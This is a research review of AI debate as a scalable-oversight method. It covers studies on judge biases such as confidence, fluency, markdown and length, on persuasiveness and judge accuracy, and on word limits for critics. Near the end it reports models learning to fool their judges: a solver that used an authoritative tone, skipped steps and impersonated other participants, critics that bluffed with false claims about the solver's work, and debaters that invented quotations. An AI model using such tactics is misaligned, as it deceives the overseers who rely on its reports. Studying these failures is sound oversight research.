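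People can convey confidence well in text. In the experiments in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, pairs of people had to agree on an answer when one partner had stronger evidence. The better-informed partner tended to be more confident and more persuasive. This worked about as well in typed chat as face to face, so the confidence must have come across mostly through the words.

People who suggested an answer first also tended to be more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Speaking first was a reasonable cue in those conversations, because people with strong evidence did so on almost three times as many trials as people with weak evidence. In a debate with an assigned speaking order, it doesn't indicate who has better evidence. A judge who has learned from ordinary conversation that knowledgeable people speak up early would make roughly the mistake that Liu and colleagues'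 participants seem to have made, although nobody has shown that this habit explains their mistake.

*Own and others' confidence in social information use* reports two experiments in which participants could revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Participants didn't know how accurate the others were, and the others' confidence influenced them most when their own was low. This is a concern for scalable oversight, where the judge is unsure by design.

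*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, in every language tested, people relied too heavily on answers that a model had worded with certainty. How certain a model sounds also varies with the language, probably by more than its knowledge does. Strong expressions of certainty made up 80% of the confidence markers in GPT-4o's Mandarin answers and 42% in its English ones, while most of the markers in its Japanese answers were hedges.

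Fluency, or how easily someone takes in a statement, has a smaller but similar influence. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others about half the time. Repetition has a similar effect, apparently because a familiar sentence is easier to process. *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, put this effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

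These experiments mostly used isolated trivia statements, with no opponent to contest them and little reason for participants to think hard, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to debates. The direction of the effects is still relevant to claim graphs. A ban on duplicate nodes would remove some repetition, but short, clean sentences in boxes are very easy to read, and the format would give that advantage to false claims as well as true ones.

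In the classic study on length, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. When the exam wouldn't affect the students personally, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were poor. When it would affect them, extra arguments helped only if they were good. A judge who cares about the answer and has time to think should therefore be harder to persuade through quantity alone. The paid participants who read about a missing briefcase may not have met those conditions, and a model that grades thousands of debates for a training run might not either. A word limit on each node wouldn't remove the effect, because Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of points and a debater could still add nodes.

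### Formatting and length with model judges

Controlled tests are much easier to run on model judges, because a researcher can show them thousands of pairs that differ in one respect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The style score below is the share of pairs in which the model preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred plain prose. The length score is calculated the same way for answers padded to nearly three times their original length.

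| Judge model | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some models prefer markdown much more strongly than people do, so better layout alone doesn't explain their preference. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, while the four models with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

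The length results are less uniform. Three of the five models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. All five could still tell when a longer answer was better, choosing a complete answer over one that broke off early in at least 88% of cases. A general rule that model judges favour length would be wrong for two of these five, and newer models may differ again.

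A claim graph would eliminate the markdown advantage by giving both debaters the same format. Stripping the formatting from both transcripts would also eliminate it, with one line of code and almost no loss of content. Large formatting effects are therefore a strong reason to standardise how debates look, but a much weaker reason to break them into claims.

Some methods improve the judge without changing the text. The best method Soumik tested has the judge score several criteria and reason step by step, then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgments, though, because if people share some of a model's weakness for style, the model could make the same mistakes they do.

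Wording matters as well as formatting. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive phrasing swayed all 14 model judges they tested.

It is harder to tell what a model is responding to when it judges a whole speech. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models score 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated. The stronger models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did, though they gave lower scores. The most common reasons one of the better models gave for its scores included strong arguments and overall coherence. A coherent speech is often better argued too, so a single holistic score can't show how much each quality contributed.

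### AI judges and legal argument

Legal disputes are a closer parallel to AI debate because an advocate argues each side and a judge decides between them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) simulated such disputes at Maynooth University and University College Dublin, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Another set of models, in 20 configurations, then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided who should win.

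Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would win about half the time if only the merits of a case counted. The stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of their contests on average, depending on the judge. The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive one 63% to over 90% of the time.

These numbers are much larger than 8.6 points, but they measure persuasiveness as a whole. One advocate may have been more persuasive than another because it wrote better prose or because it found a better legal argument. We also can't calculate a truth advantage, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases without an agreed right answer. In such cases, following the better argument is arguably the judge's job.

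Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form by giving the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If weak advocates were losing because they had missed important points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. It did so for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and never significant. In a second test, advocates with the summary faced copies of themselves without it and won all eight match-ups, by margins from almost nothing (51%) to substantial (68%).

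So content made some difference, and the rest may not all have been style, because two advocates with the same list of arguments can still choose different ones. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, made the text of the law its main argument in 35% of its submissions. GPT-4o, the weakest, did so in 14% and usually appealed to the law's purpose instead. Submissions built around the text won more often, though perhaps because advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them. A claim graph would fully preserve this difference in strategy.

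Some evidence suggests that the model judges were responding to things people don't value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which is barely better than chance, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for checking the model judges.

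Suttle and Lillis also ran the test that the detective stories lacked, by repeating contests with the order of the two sides reversed. This changed the winner in 11% of contests for the steadiest judge and 58% for the least steady. Only eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured one position. For the others the changes mostly cancelled out, which may be why Soumik found almost no position bias in models that compared identical answers. Order can still decide an individual contest when a judge has no average preference for either position.

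GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least steady judge, abandoning its original decision 82% of the time when given an argument for only one side. Yet it looked hard to persuade by the main measure, because stronger advocates won only 58% to 59% of their contests in front of it, about the lowest figure in the study. It apparently couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better, so the better advocate gained little. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar score, about 61%, but for a different reason. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its decision in only about one in ten cases when given only one side's argument.

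If the stronger debater wins less often when a claim graph replaces prose, the graph may have removed the effect of style, or it may have left the judge unable to follow the argument. Researchers need to test with questions that have known answers to tell which happened.

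## Why more persuasive debaters sometimes made judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could check whether debaters that won more votes also made judges more accurate. With model judges, the more persuasive the debater was, the more often the judge picked the true answer. A format that makes debaters less persuasive might therefore also make judges less accurate, depending on what made the winning debaters persuasive.

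### Twenty debaters and a rating system

The stories in the experiment were about 7,000 tokens long. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, a public reading-comprehension dataset, and Khan and colleagues kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Judges who saw just the question and the two possible answers scored close to chance.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
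|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered around 60% of the accuracy the model lost when it couldn't. The human results come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on 47 questions, across debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues chose these judges because they agreed with one another and explained their answers well. A developer who didn't know the right answers could select judges the same way.

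The debaters and consultants behind these figures were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had optimised to be persuasive. To test whether the optimisation mattered, they needed debaters of many different strengths, and they made most of them with a method called best-of-N. At each turn the debater writes N candidate arguments, and a second model, called the preference model, picks the one it rates most persuasive. Only that argument enters the transcript. Raising N selects more strongly for persuasiveness, without any training and without anyone needing to know which answer is true.

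Debaters normally chose their arguments using GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, the same model that judged the debates. Neither the preference model nor the judge had seen the story. Some debaters revised their drafts in response to critiques, either in addition to best-of-N or instead of it, but revision was less effective than best-of-N at making them persuasive.

Four base models with different amounts of optimisation gave 20 debaters. Each played four matches against others on a set of 291 questions, arguing both sides so that an easy assignment gave nobody an advantage. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the formula predicts that

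win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% win rate, which rises to 64% with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead. Debaters generally had a higher rating when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings overall.

The debates between copies, which measured judge accuracy, used 400 new questions. Both sides have the same pair of ratings there, so the formula reduces to

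expected judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400)),

where *A* is the truth advantage in Elo points. By this formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of roughly 200 points, and 88% to roughly 350. The growing truth advantage and the rising accuracy are therefore close to being one finding measured twice, although it is reassuring that it held on new questions. What needs explaining is why *A* grew with overall persuasiveness at all, since tricks that help both sides equally leave it unchanged.

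Judge accuracy also rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, though both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo throughout.

### Why persuasive consultants had the opposite effect

Optimising consultants in the same way made judges less accurate. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Write *W* for the share of all consultancies in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer, when half of the assigned answers are true. A consultant can't win more than 100% of the time with the truth, so any average above 50% limits how far apart its two win rates can be:

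judge accuracy ≤ 150% − *W*, for *W* of at least 50%.

A judge who accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, and one who always accepts it is right exactly half the time. Debates between copies of the same model have no such limit, because exactly one side wins each debate and the average win rate stays at 50%.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research, reports that the model judge in an earlier study, apparently Khan and colleagues' experiment, believed its consultant about 90% of the time. This suggests that the consultancy judge was unusually gullible, and the comparison with debate partly reflects that.

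Khan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that RLHF had already taught their models to argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so optimisation had more room to improve the false side. But the same should have happened in debate, where the preference model's scores varied more widely for candidate arguments on the false side, giving best-of-N more bad arguments to discard. The truth advantage grew anyway, presumably because the other debater could read the same story and respond.

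### What the winning debaters did differently

In this experiment, "persuasive" meant only that a debater won votes from a model judge, not that it was eloquent. Several features of the design limited how much eloquence could help. Khan and colleagues noticed early on that their model judges favoured longer arguments, so they asked for about 100 words per turn and rejected anything under 70 or over 150. The more persuasive debaters therefore can't have won simply by writing much more.

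Their use of evidence did change. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more quotations that matched the story word for word. Their quotations also tended to be longer, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. The judge had instructions to trust only quotations that the tool had verified, so a preference model choosing what would persuade that judge would probably favour verified quotations. Because length was limited, quoting more presumably also left debaters less room for their own words.

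Human judges relied on quotations as well. In a survey partway through the project, 13 of the 16 who replied said they mostly based their decisions on quotes. The researchers also read every transcript that had led a person to the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the true answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a line in the story that would have settled the matter. It had failed to answer its opponent's points properly in 26% of them. In another 26% the true answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations at all. (The categories overlap.)

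All this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the extra persuasiveness came largely from better evidence. The preference model chose between complete arguments, so an argument with a better quotation may also have explained it more clearly or sounded more certain, and the win rate doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers could test the effect of wording by keeping the quotations the same, having a debater write many versions of the surrounding prose, and selecting the most persuasive one. If accuracy still rose, the wording would be helping judges find the truth.

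The base model predicted persuasiveness better than the amount of optimisation did. A more capable model probably understands the story better, finds better quotations and writes better prose, so comparing GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo can't separate these effects. The rise in accuracy within a single model as N increased is more informative, because only the selection changed.

When GPT-4-Base replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, judge accuracy fell and its link with debater skill weakened. This could mean that best-of-N had not simply been picking out good evidence, since a different model should have been able to do that too. But GPT-4-Base was strongly biased by the order of its options, so it may just have been a poor selector.

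The debaters also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so Khan and colleagues adjusted the prompts and used plausible wrong answers to reduce this. Some of the advantage of defending the correct answer may therefore come from the honesty training of 2023 models rather than from any general difficulty with lying. The researchers doubt whether the result would hold for models that are trying to deceive.

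The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is much less certain with human judges. People judging completed transcripts were right 86% to 92% of the time across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, even though those debaters ranged from unoptimised to best-of-16. Accuracy was lower with two less persuasive debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and one on GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). But human judges did about equally well with both, although the ratings predict that the Claude debater would win 69% of matches between them. Different experiments used different questions, so noise could have hidden small effects. Still, people and models apparently weren't persuaded by quite the same things.

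### How the finding held up

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win instead of filtering what they wrote. They again used reading-comprehension questions, and the training data came from debates between copies of the model. Model judges were more accurate when they read debates by models trained to win. Training consultants to persuade didn't reliably raise or lower accuracy. The team had also trained a calibrated judge, whose confidence should match how often it is right, and this may explain why accuracy didn't fall as it had in the earlier study.

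The gains looked smaller when the judge could see what the debaters saw. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that their study found weak or null effects when nothing was hidden from the judge. It also notes that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can read the passage, and infers that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. That fits the quotation results, since a judge that has never read the story learns something new from almost any accurate quotation.

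The benefit of persuasiveness may also require opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a protocol in which models try to resolve a disagreement together, and used best-of-N to select the most persuasive of up to four candidate arguments. Final judge accuracy barely improved. In some cases, the steps that led toward the truth became better calibrated while the misleading ones became worse, and these changes largely cancelled out.

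### When the judge can check the work

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked what conditions debate needs to help when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested.

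| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, in debates it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 53% |

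The gains are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong answers. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points because it raised the judge's score without the critic.

Judges gained from a critic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic was present. Because neither condition was met in those two pairs, the results from all five pairs don't show which one mattered more.

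*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of a successful criticism. A program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected requests only when *s* was smaller than *n*. The critic pointed this out and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5. On its own, the judge had approved the program after checking the sample inputs. Given the critic's test case, it worked out the bound itself and rejected the program.

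A claim graph could keep everything that mattered in that criticism as two short nodes, "The program accepts *n* = 3, *s* = 3" and "The smallest possible sum is 5." The judge could check either one without reading a speech.

Their example of a failure would also be easy to put into nodes. A critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0. The judge drew up a table that appeared to check this, but it assumed the program had a special rule for 0 that wasn't in the code. The judge then confidently rejected the objection. Presenting a correct claim in a plain format doesn't help if the judge doesn't actually check it.

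This setup is quite different from what the rest of the field calls AI debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer, so nobody had to defend a falsehood. In the LessWrong comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that this was really a "scaffolded grader", and one of the researchers appears to have agreed that the format wasn't adversarial. The experiment also never varied how persuasive the critic was, so it shows how a persuasive argument can help a judge, but not that making arguments more persuasive generally will.

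Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* varied the pressure to persuade. For each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof problems, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which let them calculate what would happen if either side picked its best option from a larger or smaller sample. They measured how often the chosen solution was correct, which matters more for training than how often the judge's verdicts are correct.

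Without a critic, choosing the solutions that best persuaded the judge led it to approve more solutions to the coding problems, but fewer of them were correct. On the logic puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the loss on the coding problems, so a more persuasive proposer could again be a more accurate one. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference, but the estimates were noisy and Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have ruled out a benefit.

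One critique shows why a concrete claim can persuade for the wrong reasons. The problem asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network with several arms. A proposed solution's formula gave 6 for the smallest two-armed case. The winning critique stated that the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct dropped to zero. It had been 59% after a critique that found no counterexample.

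The formula was wrong, but so was the critique, which gave the answer as 4. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the end of either arm and then four more on average to reach the other end. The judge reached the right verdict because the critique confidently gave a specific but incorrect number. Evidence usually comes as specific claims, so a judge has some reason to find such claims persuasive. But a debater under pressure to win could learn to make specific claims without evidence, and a claim graph would still display a false one like "The correct answer is 4" very clearly.

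### Human judges improved and model judges varied

Carro and colleagues tested debate in 2026 without giving the debaters a hidden text. Before reading anything, participants said which of two statements about a scientific or technological development they believed. The researchers arranged for roughly half to start with a mistaken general view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who then read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

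The contrast is less clear than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its improvement could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low score to be followed by a more typical one. The groups finished nine points apart, but the reported percentages imply about 92 readers in one group and 80 in the other, and with so few readers a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Still, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did, by 10% overall.

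Results for model judges were much less consistent. When the researchers simply asked for an answer before and after the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change wasn't quite statistically significant, and three other proprietary models hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Every judge read debates by Claude Opus 4.5, so the same debater can help one judge and mislead another.

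This experiment didn't vary persuasiveness either, but it weakens the case for a general rule that better debaters make judges more accurate. A debater who can change a judge's mind can also talk it out of a correct answer, and a judge that starts out 85% accurate has far more correct answers than wrong ones.

A related experiment suggests that models don't necessarily win debates by arguing better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. Each model won more often when it argued for the position it had chosen beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. The debate judge may have favored the same positions as the debaters, since in debates where both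 sides spoke at the same time, it chose the same position about 85% of the time regardless of who defended it.

If that is the explanation, a claim graph wouldn't remove this source of persuasion, because a judge that already finds a position plausible will probably still find it plausible when it is written in a node.

### The truth helps AI persuaders less

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much being right helps a persuader who has no opponent. In their fourth experiment, participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed some of them for up to five minutes with an adviser, who was either another participant or GPT-5. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer and argued for the correct answer about half the time.

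| Adviser | Changed the participant's answer when arguing for the truth | When arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

GPT-5 was much more persuasive overall, but its truth advantage was less than half that of the human advisers. If each adviser argued for the truth half the time, these rates would leave participants about 66% accurate after talking to a person and 58% accurate after talking to GPT-5. However, the difference between the two truth advantages wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment is suggestive at best.

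In the human results, knowingly defending a falsehood seems to have made people worse advocates, which may be where a truth advantage comes from. People who argued against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time when arguing for the truth and 26% when arguing for a falsehood. Those who argued for their original answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time, respectively. Perhaps people defending a falsehood had no good reasons to give or sounded insincere. GPT-5 may not have either problem to the same degree.

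How much the listener knows matters too. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues chose final questions that participants were unsure about. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, changed participants' answers slightly more often with falsehoods (82%) than with truths (76%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the truth helped. This is worrying for scalable oversight, because the judge is supposed to be someone who can't easily tell what is true.

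None of these advisers faced an opponent, so the experiments are closer to consultancy than to debate, where an opponent could supply knowledge that the listener lacks. Still, the comparison suggests that the truth advantage Khan and colleagues found depends on the particular debaters, judges and evidence. It could shrink as models get better at defending false claims.

### What this means for stripping out persuasion

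One argument for keeping prose is that competition made persuasiveness a useful signal. Selecting arguments for their effect on a judge made judges more accurate without anyone having to supply the right answers, and training debaters to win had a similar effect. The selection may have favored arguments that explained why a quotation mattered or ordered a rebuttal so that it was easy to follow. If so, a claim graph would discard some of what helped the judge before anyone had identified it.

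Someone who prefers a claim graph can accept all of those results and draw the opposite conclusion. The winning debaters brought better quotations and worked under a length limit, so the persuasion that helped was mostly evidence, which a graph can preserve. In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. On this view, tone and fluency contributed little to the truth advantage, and removing them would take away an easy way for a future debater to exploit the judge.

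For questions about a hidden text, the second interpretation fits the evidence better. It is weaker for problems where the judge has to follow a chain of reasoning, because the debater's explanation may itself be the evidence the judge needs. It also assumes that the graph preserves the quotations' value to the judge, who trusted them because a tool had matched them to the story word for word. A converter that paraphrased them into claims would remove that guarantee along with the style.

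## What happened when debaters' prose was restricted

Nobody seems to have shown judges the same debates as prose and as a claim graph while also varying how persuasively the debaters wrote. But researchers have restricted debaters' prose in cruder ways, by deleting it, capping its length or forcing it into numbered steps, and not all of the results favour restriction.

### Quotations without arguments

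Khan and colleagues ran three versions of their debates about a story hidden from the judge. In the first, debaters could only quote the story. In the second, they could only argue in their own words, and in the third they did both as usual. GPT-4-Turbo served as the judge and, with best-of-16 selection, as the debaters. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. It was also least accurate with arguments alone in consultancy.

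Once this judge had the quotations, the debaters' own words made its judgments worse on balance. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that any free text makes a wrong answer easier to defend. They still kept the arguments in their main experiment, because people find quotations with arguments more natural to read than quotations alone.

This result doesn't clearly support claim graphs, because deleting the arguments removed much more than style, including false statements about the story, misleading readings of accurate quotations, and honest explanations of why a quotation mattered. The experiment can't show which of these caused the harm, and a claim graph could still contain all of them.

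A list of quotations resembles a claim graph in that both give the judge short, separate items without connecting prose. They differ in who is responsible for the words.

| | List of verified quotations | Claim graph |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words | The author of the story | A debater or a converter |
| What backs them | A tool matches them to the text | Nothing, until someone checks the claim |
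| How the items relate | The judge has to work it out | Support and attack edges |
| What a debater still controls | Which passages to show and where to cut them | Which claims to make, how to word them and how to link them |

The second row probably matters most. If its nodes are only debaters' assertions, a claim graph is more like the arguments-only version, which did worst. Attaching verified quotations to the nodes would make it more like the version that did best. The judge would still have to distrust quotations labelled unverified, and Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes believed them despite being told not to.

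Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found similar evidence with human judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They paid 14 freelance writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories, and argue for a right or wrong answer in at most 500 characters. The writers also picked one to three short snippets as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The main judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with each passage. They saw the passage alone, with both sides' snippets, or with both sides' snippets and arguments.

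Workers were most accurate with the snippets and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. In a follow-up survey, those who said they read the snippets had done significantly better than those who didn't. Whether they read the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter said they mistrusted them. Workers could also click on a snippet to go to that place in the story. The two writers argued independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes.

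The same group added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and let judges abstain when unsure. When the incentive to abstain was weak, judges who read arguments were slightly less accurate than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and disappeared with a stronger incentive. Arguments for the correct answer received higher quality ratings than those for the wrong one. These ratings mix content with presentation, but it is discouraging that reading the arguments didn't help even when those for the correct answer looked better.

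Quotations can also mislead on their own. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained models to pick the one sentence in a passage that would best support an assigned answer (*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*). People then read only that sentence and answered a four-option question.

| What people read | Chose the assigned answer when it was right | When it was wrong |
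|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| One sentence chosen by the best model | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The model wrote no prose and only supplied quotations, with no one quoting for the other side. This almost doubled the votes for wrong answers, adding 15 points. It added 22 points for right answers, so the truth advantage still grew.

The way sentences were selected also affected how well they persuaded people. Some of the selecting models tried every sentence on the judge model and kept whichever worked best, while others had learned to predict how that judge would react. Overall, people chose the assigned answer 38.4% of the time when shown the first group's selections and 42.0% when shown the second group's. Perez and colleagues suspect that trying every sentence sometimes turned up ones that exploited a quirk of the judge model. If they are right, a debater can exploit a judge model's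 quirks even when limited to accurate quotations.

### Longer arguments and extra rounds

Khan and colleagues also tested how argument length affected debaters' success. When debaters revised their drafts in response to criticism, their arguments grew longer and won more often, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. So they told GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument and entered the six resulting debaters in a tournament on 291 questions. Elo ratings rose with the word count.

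They took this as a sign that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. The ratings alone don't establish that, because a 300-word argument also has room for more quotations, and a debater with three times the space may deserve to win more often. The ratings also don't show whether the judge would become less accurate if both sides wrote 300 words.

Adding rounds comes closer to answering that, since it gives both sides more text. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in debates of up to six rounds, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because debaters needed that many to criticise each other and reply. Extra prose can therefore make a weak judge less accurate even when both sides get the same amount.

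### Answers without speeches

The most drastic restriction is to remove the speeches and show judges only the debaters' answers. Elasky and Nakasako tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B as debaters and smaller models from the same families, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, as judges. The debaters chose their own answers, so both could be right or both wrong. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the answers were at least as accurate as judges who also read the speeches.

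Most of the harm came from programming problems that both debaters had got wrong. On those problems, the GPT-5 judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancies. Debates changed 21% of its verdicts from those it gave when shown only the answers, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

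A claim graph might not correct the misleading impression, which came partly from having two opposing cases. The graph's attack edges would make the opposition even more obvious. The judge would also need a way to reject both answers.

However, deleting speeches looks like a bad idea with better judges. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with stronger models, the judges that gained from debate did so by checking the critic's objections. Cutting text doesn't necessarily make a judge more careful, either. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, limiting debates to opening statements lowered the share of verdicts that the gpt-oss judge checked for itself from 31% to 16%.

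### Training a critic under a word limit

None of those experiments involved training the debaters, but Kenton and colleagues trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. As the solver, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was correct, and this judge stayed fixed throughout training.

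The judge voted eight times on each debate. If it voted to accept the answer six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles could reason privately at any length, and the judge saw only their visible text. The critic's visible text had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, with a penalty that grew with every word over it. The solver's first answer had no limit.

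| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critic under a word limit | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and the comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one trained on the true answers.

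Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after the peak while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to use an authoritative tone, skip steps and impersonate other participants, and the judge's checking became shorter and more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two points, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

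The word limit appears to have been necessary for this. Kenton and colleagues write in their commentary on the work that the solver's accuracy collapsed in the early runs where ever-longer critiques won over the judge. They now expect a debater to hack the judge unless something restrains it.

They also worry that the limit stops the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. That is plausible, but their results don't show it. Peak accuracy was similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, so the shortest limit probably didn't cut much that the judge needed. The limit may do less harm in competition mathematics than in other fields, because a critic can often identify a bad step in a sentence, while an objection to the design of an experiment might need several paragraphs. The researchers haven't reported results for limits between 150 words and none, so the point at which the critic starts to win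 through length is unknown.

When limited to 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, including by making false claims about what the solver had written.

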